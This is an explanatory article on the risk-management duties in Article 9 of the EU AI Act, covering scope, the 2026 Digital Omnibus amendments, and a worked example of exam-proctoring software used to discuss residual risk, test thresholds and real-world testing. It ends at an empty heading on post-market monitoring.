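# Article 9 of the EU AI Act: the risk management system for high-risk AI

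## What Article 9 requires, whom it binds and when it applies

Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to run a risk management system. This is a documented process for working out what harm an AI system could do to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, reducing that harm, and repeating this throughout the system's life. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Article 9 will apply to a first group of high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to a second from 2 August 2028.

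The AI Act takes the form of product-safety law. European legislators have long set requirements that manufacturers of toys, lifts and medical devices must meet before selling them, and the Act applies this method to software. Its aims are wider than those of earlier product-safety law, because Article 1, which Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces in its consolidated wording, covers fundamental rights as well as health and safety. Unfair treatment of a job applicant therefore counts as harm, as does an injury from a machine.

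### Two routes to high-risk status

Most AI systems fall outside Article 9. In its FAQ on the Act, the European Commission gives an estimate from the drafting period that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements. The Act's heavy requirements apply to high-risk systems, and a system can qualify as high-risk in two ways under Article 6.

An AI system is high-risk under the product route if it is a product covered by one of the EU laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example. In July 2026 legislators narrowed this route through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Software that serves only convenience, efficiency or user assistance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would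 endanger health and safety.

The other route to high-risk status is Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas such as education, employment and law enforcement. The list includes software that sorts CVs for recruiters. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. However, a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, and this will cover most tools that rank applicants. The Commission was due to give providers guidelines on these rules by 2 February 2026. It published its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI general principles* (2026) for consultation in May.

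### The provider and the basic terms

Article 16 places the Article 9 duty on the provider, which Article 9(1) does not name. A provider is a person or body that builds an AI system, or commissions someone else to build it, and then supplies it to others or starts using it under its own name or trademark. SpringLex's *Article 99 Penalties* includes the full definition, which applies whether or not the provider charges money. A provider that supplies the EU market is bound wherever it has its offices.

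Suppose a software company sells an employer a tool that ranks job applications. The company is the provider. The employer is the deployer, the person or body that uses the system under its own authority and not for personal, non-professional purposes. The intended purpose is the use that the company states in its documents, including the context and conditions of use. Here, it might be ranking applicants for office jobs, with a recruiter reading every application. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside that purpose that can result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. An obvious example is a recruiter who is short of time and reads only the top ten applications.

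The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Paragraph 5 uses the word "hazard" without defining it. In product safety, a hazard is a potential source of harm, which here might be past hiring records with few women in senior posts. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the provider has taken its measures.

A company that turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, for instance by adapting a general chatbot to score exam papers, becomes the provider of the high-risk system and must comply with Article 9. It can hardly assess risks in a system that it did not build and cannot inspect, so the European Union's Digital Omnibus specifies that the original provider must supply technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. The original provider has no such duty if it had clearly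 specified that nobody should convert its system to high-risk use.

### The ten paragraphs as one process

The European Commission's *Article 9* page has the ten paragraphs in their legal order, which is not quite the order of the work. Rearranged, they form this process:

| Step | Paragraph | What the provider does |
|---|---|---|
| Set up | 1, 2 | Establishes, implements, documents and maintains the process, and reviews it regularly over the system's whole lifecycle |
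| Identify | 2(a) | Finds and analyses the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of intended use |
| Evaluate | 2(b) | Estimates and evaluates the risks of intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse |
| Limit | 3 | Counts only risks that design, development or technical information can reasonably reduce or remove |
| Reduce | 2(d), 4, 5 | Adopts targeted measures, from safer design to controls, information and training for deployers |
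| Judge | 5 | Decides whether the residual risk is acceptable, for each hazard and overall |
| Test | 6 to 8 | Tests the system before release, against metrics and thresholds set in advance |
| Update | 2(c) | Evaluates further risks that emerge from post-market monitoring, the review of experience with systems already in use |
| Protect the vulnerable | 9 | Considers, at every step, likely adverse effects on people under 18 and other vulnerable groups |
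| Combine | 10 | May merge the process with one that other EU law requires |

The risk management process is iterative, and the provider may have to return to the start because of data from the system's use or a change in the system. In its FAQ, the European Commission expects providers to anticipate how a high-risk system will later evolve as part of their risk management.

Articles 10 to 15 already impose specific requirements on the same systems, covering data, documentation, record-keeping, information for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Legal commentary on the Commission's 2021 draft described Article 9 as a backup to these requirements, because a provider can meet all of them and still have a system that may hurt people. Article 9 requires the provider to look for the remaining risks and reduce them to an acceptable level.

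The final text largely supports this reading of Article 9 as a backup, since paragraph 5 still requires a judgement about residual risk that compliance with the other requirements can't replace. But the article also coordinates the Act's requirements. Paragraph 4 has the provider consider how they interact when applied together, and paragraph 5 counts the information that Article 13 requires for deployers among the risk management measures. Paragraph 6 uses testing to confirm compliance with all the requirements. The more important difference from the Commission's draft is paragraph 3, which the Council, the body of member state governments, proposed during the negotiations. It excludes from Article 9 some of the risks that the other requirements leave unaddressed.

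### The limit in paragraph 3

Article 9 covers only risks that the provider may reasonably mitigate or eliminate through the system's development or design, or by supplying adequate technical information. If the ranking tool marks applicants down for career breaks, which puts women at a disadvantage, Article 9 covers the risk because the provider can change the data or the scoring. If most large employers in a region buy the same tool, an applicant whom it ranks low loses nearly every chance of work there, even if each ranking is defensible on its own. That harm comes from the number of buyers, and a better design would do little about it, so it probably falls outside Article 9.

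Taken literally, the limit also applies to the final judgement on the system, so the "overall residual risk" would leave out any risk that neither design nor information can reduce, however severe. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because a warning in the instructions is technical information, and a clear warning reduces most risks at least slightly. To exclude a risk, a provider has to show that neither a redesign nor a warning would reasonably help.

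### Application dates and systems already on the market

The original Act set starting dates of 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2027 for AI in Annex I products. The Digital Omnibus moved these to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. In the recitals, EU legislators explained that technical standards, guidance and national authorities were late, and argued that the resulting costs did not justify keeping the old date. By October 2026 only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had come out, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated that month.

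The Commission had proposed a more flexible start. According to the European Commission's FAQ, the rules would have applied once standards and other support were available, and at the latest 16 months after the original date for Annex III systems and 12 months after it for products. The final start dates are those deadlines, with no link to standards. Providers now know when the duty begins, but they may have to meet it before the standards are finished.

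The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 9. The European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 labels every passage that the Omnibus added or amended, and Article 9 has no such label. The Omnibus did amend the neighbouring Articles 6 and 10.

Article 9 will apply to a system that was on the market or in service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. The European Union's legislators clarified that this exemption covers a type and model, not single copies. If a company lawfully sells one copy of its ranking tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same tool after the relevant date without an Article 9 process, as long as the design stays the same. That gives providers a reason to release early. How useful the exemption is will depend on the product, because few software companies leave a design unchanged for years. Providers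 and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

### Overlap with other EU law

Many providers already run a risk management process because another EU law requires one. Paragraph 10 allows them to make the Article 9 steps part of that process, or to combine the two. The Commission's 2021 draft had a similar rule for credit institutions only, and the final text extends it to every provider in this position.

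The official guidance for medical devices is *Interplay between the Medical Devices Regulation* (2025), a set of questions and answers published in June 2025 by the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), in which the member states are represented. The AI Board, the equivalent group under the AI Act, also endorsed the guidance, but it is not legally binding. Like Article 9, medical device law requires a continuous, iterative process over the whole lifecycle, so the two sets of requirements fit together well. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the MDCG encourages manufacturers to build the AI Act's additional requirements into their existing procedures and documents. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026) notes that manufacturers must still cover both sets of requirements in full. For example, a file that deals thoroughly with injury to patients but never considers discrimination between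 them would fall short.

For banks, the main high-risk use is credit scoring, which Annex III lists. A&O Shearman's *EBA letter on outcome of EBA's EU AI Act mapping exercise* (2025) reports that the European Banking Authority (EBA) began comparing the Act's high-risk requirements with banking and payments law in January 2025. The EBA found no significant contradictions and no immediate need for new guidelines of its own, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA factsheet AI Act implications for the EU banking and payments sector*. However, this gives a bank little practical help in merging the Article 9 process with its existing risk management. Banking rules on risk chiefly protect the bank's soundness, whereas Article 9 protects the loan applicant. Paragraph 10 also matters only to a bank that is itself the provider. A bank that buys its scoring system from a vendor is a deployer, and the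 vendor is responsible for the Article 9 process.

The European Union's Digital Omnibus requires the Commission to publish guidelines on paragraph 10 by 1 August 2027. The guidelines are to cover overlap between the Act and the product laws in Section A of Annex I, which include medical device law but not banking law.

The Omnibus also added Article 2(13), which lets the Commission limit the application of specific requirements, including those in Article 9, where a Section A product law already provides equivalent or higher protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission must adopt the necessary acts by 2 August 2027, and Parliament or the Council can block them. The power covers only systems that are high-risk by the product route, so it does not apply to credit scoring.

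Article 9 no longer directly covers machinery, although its text has not changed since 2024. Legislators moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, where only a few of the Act's provisions apply. The Commission must write corresponding requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

### Supervision and fines

Among Annex III systems, only biometric systems can currently require an outside assessor before release. Providers of other Annex III systems check their own compliance, which authorities can review afterwards. These are usually national market surveillance authorities, which can demand full access to a provider's documentation, according to *EU AI Act Decoded* by the law firm Steptoe. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to them under Article 85, which Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces.

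The European Union's Digital Omnibus makes the AI Office, part of the Commission, solely responsible for some systems in place of national authorities. It covers AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines, and most systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. A company that builds a recruitment tool on its own language model would answer to the AI Office, while a competitor that licenses the same model would answer to a national authority. Under the second rule, national authorities remain responsible for AI in Annex I products and for certain systems that banks provide.

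Article 99 penalises non-compliance with Article 9 indirectly, as a breach of the provider's obligations under Article 16. The maximum fine, in SpringLex's copy of the provision, is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the ceiling for companies with a turnover above €500 million. For small and medium-sized companies, and since the Omnibus also for small mid-caps, the lower figure applies. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) gives a higher maximum of €35 million or 7% for prohibited AI practices. The AI Office can also impose periodic payments of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day that a company fails to carry out the Office's decisions.

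## Identifying risks, reducing them and judging what remains

Suppose a company sells schools software that watches pupils through a webcam during exams and flags suspected cheating. The software is high-risk under point 3(d) of Annex III, which covers "monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour of students" (Commission, *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III*, 2026). In one year, it monitors 20,000 pupils who do not cheat and wrongly flags 1% of them, or 200. The instructions tell schools to review the recording before they accuse anyone. Reviewers clear 90% of the 200, and the other 20 are wrongly accused. Each step of Article 9 applies to this example.

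### Finding and estimating the risks

The Act does not prescribe a method for identifying risks under paragraph 2(a). The company could search databases of past AI incidents, work through lists of common failures, or discuss scenarios with teachers and pupils. Wrongful flags are the obvious risk, but a wider search would also show that recordings of children could leak and that some pupils do worse when they know a camera is on them.

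Legal writers disagree about how long a provider must keep looking for risks. Commentators on the 2021 draft proposed that the effort should grow with the possible harm, so that a provider would find it hard to argue that a catastrophe was unforeseeable. Writers who apply economics to Article 9 would let the provider stop once further searching costs more than the harm it is likely to prevent. The two approaches will often require the same amount of searching, because finding a grave risk prevents more harm and so justifies more effort. They differ when a risk is grave but a search is very unlikely to reveal it.

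Paragraph 2(b) requires the company to estimate and evaluate the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. In the explanation reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 65* page, the legislators link such misuse to "readily predictable human behaviour". Which behaviour is predictable depends on the system and how people use it.

A school that is short of staff might skip the review and treat every flag as proof of cheating. The instructions forbid this, but the company should expect it, because reviewing recordings takes time and a flag is easy to mistake for a finding. A company that sells only to schools could not reasonably expect a shop to use the software on its customers to catch thieves, so it need not plan for that before release. If data from actual use later show that shops are doing this, the company has to evaluate the risk under paragraph 2(c).

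### Pupils under 18 and pupils with disabilities

School exam software is clearly likely to harm some people under 18 or in other vulnerable groups, whom paragraph 9 singles out. The paragraph sets no stricter limit for these groups, but a provider that has considered them properly will find it hard to rely on averages across everyone affected.

Suppose that 1,000 of the 20,000 pupils have a disability that affects how they move or where they look. The software wrongly flags 5% of them, or 50 pupils, and about 0.8% of the other 19,000, or 150 pupils. The average is still 1%. If reviewers clear 90% of the wrongly flagged pupils in each group, 5 pupils with disabilities and 15 others are wrongly accused. A pupil with a disability is then more than six times as likely to be wrongly accused as a pupil without one.

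To measure this difference, the company has to know which pupils have a disability, but EU data protection law restricts the use of health data. The EU's Digital Omnibus added Article 4a, which exceptionally allows providers to use such data to detect and correct bias. The company must show that synthetic or anonymised data would not be sufficient, and must delete the health data after correcting the bias.

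### Information from the supplier of a model

The company may not know why its software flags honest pupils, because another firm may have trained the model that interprets the video. Article 25(4) requires the two firms to have a written agreement. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, it must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply fully with the Act, based on the generally acknowledged state of the art.

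The firms have to work out the details themselves. The exam company would want the model's error rates for different groups of pupils, a list of known failures, and access to the model for testing on the company's own recordings. It would also want notice before the supplier changes the model, since a new version could raise the rate of wrongful flags even if the company's own code stays the same.

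Legislators tightened this duty in 2026. During the negotiations, MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* described the change as extending cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose AI models. Article 25(4) now lists AI models among what a supplier may provide, and the EU's Digital Omnibus made breaches subject to fines. The new penalty applies to "providers and operators", so it is less clear whether authorities could fine a firm that supplies only a minor tool.

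Suppliers that publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence need no agreement, unless they are supplying a general-purpose model. A small company that downloads an open general-purpose model therefore needs an agreement with a developer that may have little reason to negotiate. Voluntary contract terms, which the AI Office may draw up, would help. If the supplier does not respond, the provider must still comply with Article 9, so the exam company would have to test the model itself or choose another.

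### Whether the measures must cover misuse

Article 9 is inconsistent about which risks the provider must reduce. Paragraph 2(d) requires measures against "the risks identified pursuant to point (a)", and point (a) covers only intended use. Paragraph 5(a), in the European Commission's consolidated text, refers to risks "identified and evaluated pursuant to paragraph 2", which include risks from misuse.

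If paragraph 2(d) prevails, the company must estimate the harm from schools that skip the review, but Article 9 does not require it to change the software. Suppose these schools hold a tenth of the honest sittings. All 20 of their wrongly flagged pupils face an accusation, as do 18 pupils at other schools. The total is 38, compared with 20 if every school did the review, but the company could still judge acceptability on the lower figure. It would have to mention the misuse in the instructions, which these schools ignore.

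If paragraph 5(a) prevails, the company has to count all 38 and act. It could show staff the video clip without any verdict and block a report of cheating until someone has logged a review.

The broad reading is stronger. It follows the wording of paragraph 5(a) and gives the evaluation of misuse a practical purpose. Recital 65 also expects providers to mitigate risks in light of both intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. The drafting history gives some support to the narrow reading. The acceptability test in the 2021 draft, reprinted in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023), expressly covered foreseeable misuse, but legislators dropped those words.

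Even on the broad reading, the duty has a limit. According to the European Commission's page, providers should not have to give the system specific additional training to address misuse, although the legislators encourage it where necessary. This limit makes little difference to the exam company, because it can deal with the misuse by changing the screens that staff see.

### The order of measures

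Under paragraph 5, the provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development as far as technically feasible. It must then add mitigation and control measures, where appropriate, for risks that it cannot eliminate, and give deployers the information that Article 13 requires and, where appropriate, training. Product-safety engineers have long used the same order, because a safer design protects even people who don't read or follow a warning. The exam company therefore can't issue a warning in place of a feasible redesign.

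One design measure would be to stop flagging pupils merely for looking away from the screen. Staff review and a procedure for pupils to contest flags are control measures. The information for schools needs care, because teachers may take a 1% error rate to mean that a flagged pupil has almost certainly cheated. If the software flags 100 pupils who cheated and 200 who didn't, two thirds of the flags are wrong. Few teachers will work this out for themselves, and paragraph 5 requires the provider to consider the knowledge and training it can expect of deployers.

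Some measures conflict. Keeping the recordings helps an accused pupil to contest a flag, but it also means storing more video of children. A higher threshold for flagging results in fewer false accusations but misses more cheats. Under paragraph 4, providers must aim for "an appropriate balance" between the Act's requirements in such cases, but the paragraph includes no method for finding it.

### Who judges the residual risk

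Once the measures are in place, the residual risk has to be acceptable both for each hazard and overall. The test for each hazard prevents the provider from hiding a serious problem in a good average. For example, the exam software leads to 1 wrongful accusation per 1,000 honest pupils, but the figure for those with disabilities is 5 per 1,000. The overall test accounts for risks that add up. Wrongful accusations, leaked recordings and exam stress might each be tolerable alone but too much together.

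The Act does not set an acceptable level of risk or specify who decides whether a risk is acceptable. Paragraph 5 requires only that the risk "is judged to be acceptable". In practice, the provider judges first, and a market surveillance authority or a court may later disagree.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino point out that commercial providers have an interest in resolving doubts in favour of lower costs. They also doubt that standards bodies have the legitimacy to decide such questions, because industry insiders dominate them and few members know much about human rights. They wanted regulators and affected groups to take part. Parliament proposed that Article 9 itself refer to experts and external stakeholders, but in the final Act that reference appears only in Recital 65, which asks providers to document and explain their choices and to involve these people "when relevant". One could reasonably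 expect the exam company to consult pupils and disability organisations. The Commission is due to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, and the draft standard prEN 18228 covers acceptability criteria.

An authority that investigates after a scandal knows the outcome, and may conclude too easily that the provider should have foreseen it. Some legal writers suggest borrowing a rule from company law, under which courts ask whether directors acted in good faith and on adequate information. The comparison is imperfect because directors mostly risk the money of shareholders who chose to invest, while pupils rarely choose their exam software.

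### Three rules for deciding when to stop

A strict rule would require the provider to reduce risk as far as technically feasible, whatever the cost. The best argument for this rule is that a company should not be able to trade a pupil's rights against its profits. It would also discourage providers from choosing the cheaper option whenever they are in doubt.

Medical device regulation shows the difficulty. Fraser and Bello y Villarino recount that EU law required manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible", and that in 2010 the Commission objected to a standard that let them consider cost. The standard's drafters then clarified that economic considerations could not be taken into account in Europe. Certification bodies reported that it was now unclear when manufacturers could stop reducing risks. Some consultants advised their clients to put the economic analysis in a separate document.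 The strict rule apparently made the weighing of costs less visible but did not end it.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino prefer reasonableness, a standard from negligence law that weighs the likelihood and severity of harm against the cost of a precaution and its effect on the usefulness of the activity. Lower speed limits, for instance, prevent accidents but make cars less useful. To keep the standard cautious, they recommend a version called ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a provider may omit only measures whose burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* also connects the Act's idea of acceptable residual risk to ALARP. The main objection is that people can reasonably disagree about how to weigh these factors, and the provider, which has money at stake, weighs them first.

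Under cost-benefit analysis, a provider would adopt each measure as long as it costs less than the harm it prevents. Supporters argue that any stricter rule wastes money and may keep useful systems off the market, contrary to the Act's aim of supporting innovation. Some would also accept more residual risk from a system that is very useful to society. However, this approach requires putting a price on a wrongful accusation. It also lets the provider's savings justify harm to pupils, who may get none of the money saved.

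The final text fits reasonableness best, though not perfectly. The words "technically feasible" apply to design and development and do not appear in the acceptability test. Paragraph 2(d) requires "appropriate and targeted" measures, and paragraph 3 limits the article to risks that the provider may reasonably reduce. But Parliament had proposed that risks be "reasonably judged to be acceptable" and that providers weigh measures against the system's benefits, and the final text includes neither proposal. Omitting the second counts particularly against pure cost-benefit analysis.

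### Scoring harm to fundamental rights

The Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, which seems to suggest a calculation, but severity is much harder to quantify than probability. The probability of a wrongful accusation is 20 in 20,000, or 0.1%. For severity, the company might use a five-point scale and give a wrongful accusation 4 points and a late exam result 1 point. If late results were four times as likely, multiplying probability by severity would give both the same score, though few pupils would regard them as equally bad.

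Multiplying probability by severity also doesn't account for who suffers the harm. Twenty wrongful accusations spread evenly across all pupils get the same score as twenty that fall mainly on pupils with disabilities, which may be unlawful discrimination. The camera interferes with the privacy of every pupil, so the probability is 100% and the score depends entirely on severity. A court would ask whether filming is necessary and proportionate to its aim, which the score doesn't measure.

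The Act does not require multiplication, but scores can still show whether one version of the software is better than another at avoiding the same harm. To compare different rights, the company needs written reasons as well as numbers. It should also report more than one measure, because a provider free to choose will be tempted to publish the 1% average and leave out the 5%.

### Is the exam software acceptable?

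The three rules lead to different results once the company considers further improvements. In this example, every school reviews its flags, so 20 honest pupils are accused each year, and the company prices each wrongful accusation at €5,000.

The company could retrain the software on recordings of pupils with disabilities for €40,000 a year. This would cut these pupils' rate of wrongful flags from 5% to 1% and prevent 4 accusations, at a cost of €10,000 for each one prevented. That is twice the assumed price, which is not grossly disproportionate. The company could also rebuild the whole detection model for €400,000 a year. This would prevent another 2 accusations at €200,000 each, which is forty times the assumed price.

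| Rule | Retraining for pupils with disabilities | Rebuilding the model | Honest pupils still accused each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| As far as technically feasible | Required | Required | 14 |
| Reasonableness (ALARP) | Required | Not required | 16 |
| Cost-benefit analysis | Not required | Not required | 20 |

The cost-benefit result depends on the monetary value the company assigns to avoiding a wrongful accusation, which the Act does not specify. If that value were more than €10,000, the rule would require the retraining too.

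Under each rule, the company may be allowed to stop making improvements while the remaining risk is still too high. Fraser and Bello y Villarino make this point about strict rules in particular, under which a provider can do everything feasible and still have a system whose risks outweigh its benefits. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends largely on what happens after an accusation. If the pupil gets a fair hearing and a free resit, 14 or 16 cases a year could be acceptable, especially if human invigilators make as many mistakes. If a school can cancel a year's results, neither figure looks acceptable, and the company would have to prevent that use of flags or keep the software off the market. The 20 cases under cost-benefit analysis are the hardest to defend, because 5 of them involve pupils with disabilities and the company knew how to reduce that number to 1.

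## Testing against metrics set in advance, and monitoring after release

The judgement about the exam software depended on error rates, which a provider can only learn by testing. Under paragraph 6, testing must help the provider find the most suitable risk management measures. It must also ensure that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose and complies with the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems.

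To choose between measures, the exam company could run the same recordings through two versions of the software, one of which ignores pupils who merely look away, and count the wrongful flags from each. It could also give teachers two designs of the review screen and compare how many innocent pupils they clear with each. To show compliance, it must test the version it will sell. Under paragraph 8, testing must take place at any suitable time during development, and in any event before the system goes on the market or into service.

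The company should use new recordings for the final test. If it picked the version that did best on one set of recordings, part of that version's lead was probably luck, and testing it on the same recordings would overstate its performance again.

### Setting the numbers first

In the European Commission's consolidated text, paragraph 8 requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose. A metric is what the provider measures, such as the share of honest pupils the software flags. A threshold is the value the result must meet.

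A provider that chooses its metrics after seeing the results can pick the ones that make its system look best. In *Beyond accuracy* (2026), Yorke had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, sort 1,200 questions to the British Prime Minister into 21 policy topics, and compared its answers with labels from human coders. In its standard set-up, the model agreed with the coders on 69.6% of the questions. When Yorke dropped the 291 questions on which eight set-ups of the model had disagreed, the figure rose to 79.0%, although no label had changed. A provider could get a similar gain by deciding after testing that some cases were too ambiguous to count.

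The Act does not require the provider to publish its threshold or agree it with anyone. If the system fails, Article 9 does not forbid the provider from setting a looser threshold and testing again. However, Annex IV requires the technical documentation to include dated and signed test reports, so an authority could find out that the threshold changed.

### Which metric and which threshold

The Act does not specify metrics or acceptable values. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) criticizes Article 15, which requires "appropriate" accuracy and robustness, for the same omission.

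A poorly chosen metric can hide a useless system. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) discusses an app that supposedly detects melanoma, a skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare that a program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well. If 1 pupil in 100 cheats, exam software that never flags anyone is right 99% of the time. The company that makes the software therefore has to measure separately how many honest pupils it flags and how many cheats it catches, and decide how many wrongly flagged pupils to accept in order to catch more cheats.

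A provider might set the threshold by comparing its system with people who do the same job, but it would have to choose between average and excellent people. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that the threshold should also depend on the system's role. Software that replaces a dermatologist's check-up should do better than dermatologists, while software that only supplements visits to a general practitioner may not have to. They conclude that uniform thresholds cannot work across all high-risk uses.

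Proposals differ on who should set the threshold for each use. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want a public authority to fix an acceptable failure rate before the provider tests against it, but Article 9 does not give any authority this task. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) proposes a method that fits the existing text better. The provider declares a threshold, records how it chose the number, and checks that it meets a minimum from a published benchmark or a standard. An assessor can then dispute the reasoning, though the minimum helps only in fields where someone has published one.

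### How many exam sittings are enough

The figures in this example are invented. The exam company wants to show that its software flags fewer than 1% of honest sittings. It chooses a one-sided confidence level of 95%, so software with a true rate of 1% or more would pass the test at most 5% of the time.

If the software flags nobody, 299 honest sittings are enough. If it wrongly flagged 1% of honest sittings in the long run, each sitting would have a 0.99 chance of ending without a flag, and the chance that all 299 did would be 0.99^299, or just under 0.05. If the software flags any of them, the test requires more sittings.

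| Honest sittings | False flags | Observed rate | Upper bound at 95% confidence | Rate below 1% shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 0% | just under 1.0% | Yes |
| 299 | 1 | 0.3% | about 1.6% | No |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.4% | about 0.9% | Yes |
| 1,000 | 6 | 0.6% | about 1.2% | No |

Six false flags in 1,000 sittings is a rate of 0.6%, which is below the company's threshold, but a true rate of up to about 1.2%, which is above it, could plausibly produce the same result. Whether the company has met its threshold depends on the meaning of "probabilistic threshold", which the Act does not define. If the term means only a limit on the measured rate, 0.6% is good enough. If it also includes a level of confidence, the company has to collect more data or improve the software. The stricter reading makes more sense, because otherwise a company could pass by testing ten pupils and flagging none of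 them.

Good software can also fail a small test. With a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, the software would still flag someone in 299 sittings about 78% of the time. The company might then be tempted to keep trying. If it tested ten versions, each with a true rate of exactly 1%, on fresh batches of 299 sittings, there is about a 40% chance that at least one would pass. The documentation should therefore include the failed attempts too.

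The company needs separate evidence for pupils with disabilities, who make up 5% of all pupils. A sample that mirrors the school population would need about 5,980 sittings to include 299 of theirs, so recruiting these pupils directly would be cheaper. The original software, which wrongly flags 5% of them, would flag about 15 in 299 sittings and clearly fail. The retrained version would nearly always fail too, because its 1% rate is at the limit, not below it. The company would have to improve the software further or justify a higher limit before the test.

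These calculations assume independent sittings from a representative group. Thirty pupils who each sit ten exams provide less evidence than 300 different pupils. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe a similar problem with several skin images from one patient. They also warn that a sample can have the right proportions of women and of Black patients but too few Black women, so that discrimination against them goes unnoticed.

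### Whether a pass is stable evidence

Passing a test means little if the system behaves differently the next time. Yorke ran the standard set-up five times unchanged, and on average two runs disagreed on 2.78% of the labels. The eight set-ups were almost equally accurate, at 68.2% to 70.3%, yet the label depended on the set-up for 24.3% of the questions. Consistency also did not guarantee correctness, since on 191 questions all eight agreed with each other but not with the human coders.

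If the exam software varied in the same way, it could meet the 1% limit in two tests and flag different honest pupils each time. The experiment covered one task and one older model. Yorke ran the repeats about five months after the main comparison, so some of the variation between set-ups may come from changes to the model. Although individual labels varied, the same five topics were the most common in every set-up.

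The finding with the most practical importance for Article 9 comes from Yorke's test of a rule that sends an answer to a human reviewer if the model's score for it is below 0.99. The rule selected 36.0% of answers in the standard set-up but only 0.9% when the model reasoned step by step first. Part of the gap may be an artefact of the procedure, which could read the score before the model had reached its final answer. Even so, a provider that relies on such a rule as a control measure should retest it after every change to the set-up.

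Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, propose measuring how much similarly accurate models disagree about an individual case. The provider trains many such models and counts how many decide the case each way. The conflict ratio is the smaller count divided by the number of models. If 60 of 200 models flag a pupil and 140 do not, the ratio is 0.3, and the maximum is 0.5. They tested this on artificial data in which half of the cases were effectively coin tosses. Training all the models on one sample left much of the conflict undetected, while training 200 models on resampled data gave ratios close to the true values. In a second experiment, which predicted employment from US survey data with 253 decision trees for each method, using a single training sample again revealed the least conflict.

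Frohnapfel and colleagues treated models as comparable if their accuracy was within ten percentage points of the best one. This limit is generous, and a stricter one would probably reveal less conflict. They argue that Annex IV requires information about accuracy for "specific persons", but the same passage also mentions groups, so a provider could reasonably report on groups only. They themselves doubt that a provider can assess people it has never met, and suggest giving deployers a tool to calculate the ratio.

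One reply to such findings is that a test can be reproducible without identical outputs. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, argue that the measured properties should stay stable when testers vary the conditions in a controlled way. Laboratories would report confidence intervals and how much results vary between runs and between computers. This would make a false-flag rate more credible, but it would not help a pupil whom the software flags in one run and clears in the next.

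Levy and Perl use a statistical method called RoMA, which makes small random changes to an input and estimates how often such changes would cause a wrong answer. On networks small enough for an exact calculation, its estimates were within 1% of the true values. RoMA assumes that certain scores follow a normal distribution, but with typing errors in text they often do not, which removes the formal guarantee. Levy and Perl illustrate their proposal with a braking system and a limit of one failure in a billion hours, but they have not certified a real product. Without assumptions like the one RoMA makes about scores, showing a failure rate below one in a billion at 99% confidence would take about 4.6 billion trials without a failure.

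### Testing in real-world conditions

Real exams differ from staged recordings because pupils are nervous and rooms are noisy. Paragraph 7 allows providers to test in real-world conditions under Article 60 before release, alone or with future deployers. The EU's Digital Omnibus extended this option from Annex III systems to AI in products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices.

The provider must submit a plan to the market surveillance authority and register the test. According to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.60*, the test counts as approved if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days, unless national law requires express authorisation. A test may last up to six months, and the provider can extend it by another six. Participants must give informed consent and may withdraw at any time. Law enforcement tests don't require consent if asking for it would prevent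 the test, but they must not harm participants. The provider must protect participants who are vulnerable because of age or disability, have qualified people oversee the test, and ensure that the system's outputs can be disregarded or reversed.

For the exam company, this means that a flag during the test must not lower a pupil's grade. The test also requires consent, and pupils who expect the camera to misjudge them are more likely to refuse, so the results could make the software look better than it is.

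The Omnibus also added Article 60a for products in Section B of Annex I, such as cars, aircraft and now machinery. Member states may allow real-world tests of these products, but each must first adopt a framework and notify the Commission. The provider and the authority must agree on the plan, so the authority's silence does not count as approval. The framework must include most of the Article 60 safeguards, including consent. It need not include the rule that outputs must be reversible, presumably because some outputs, such as an emergency stop, cannot be reversed.

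### Monitoring after release

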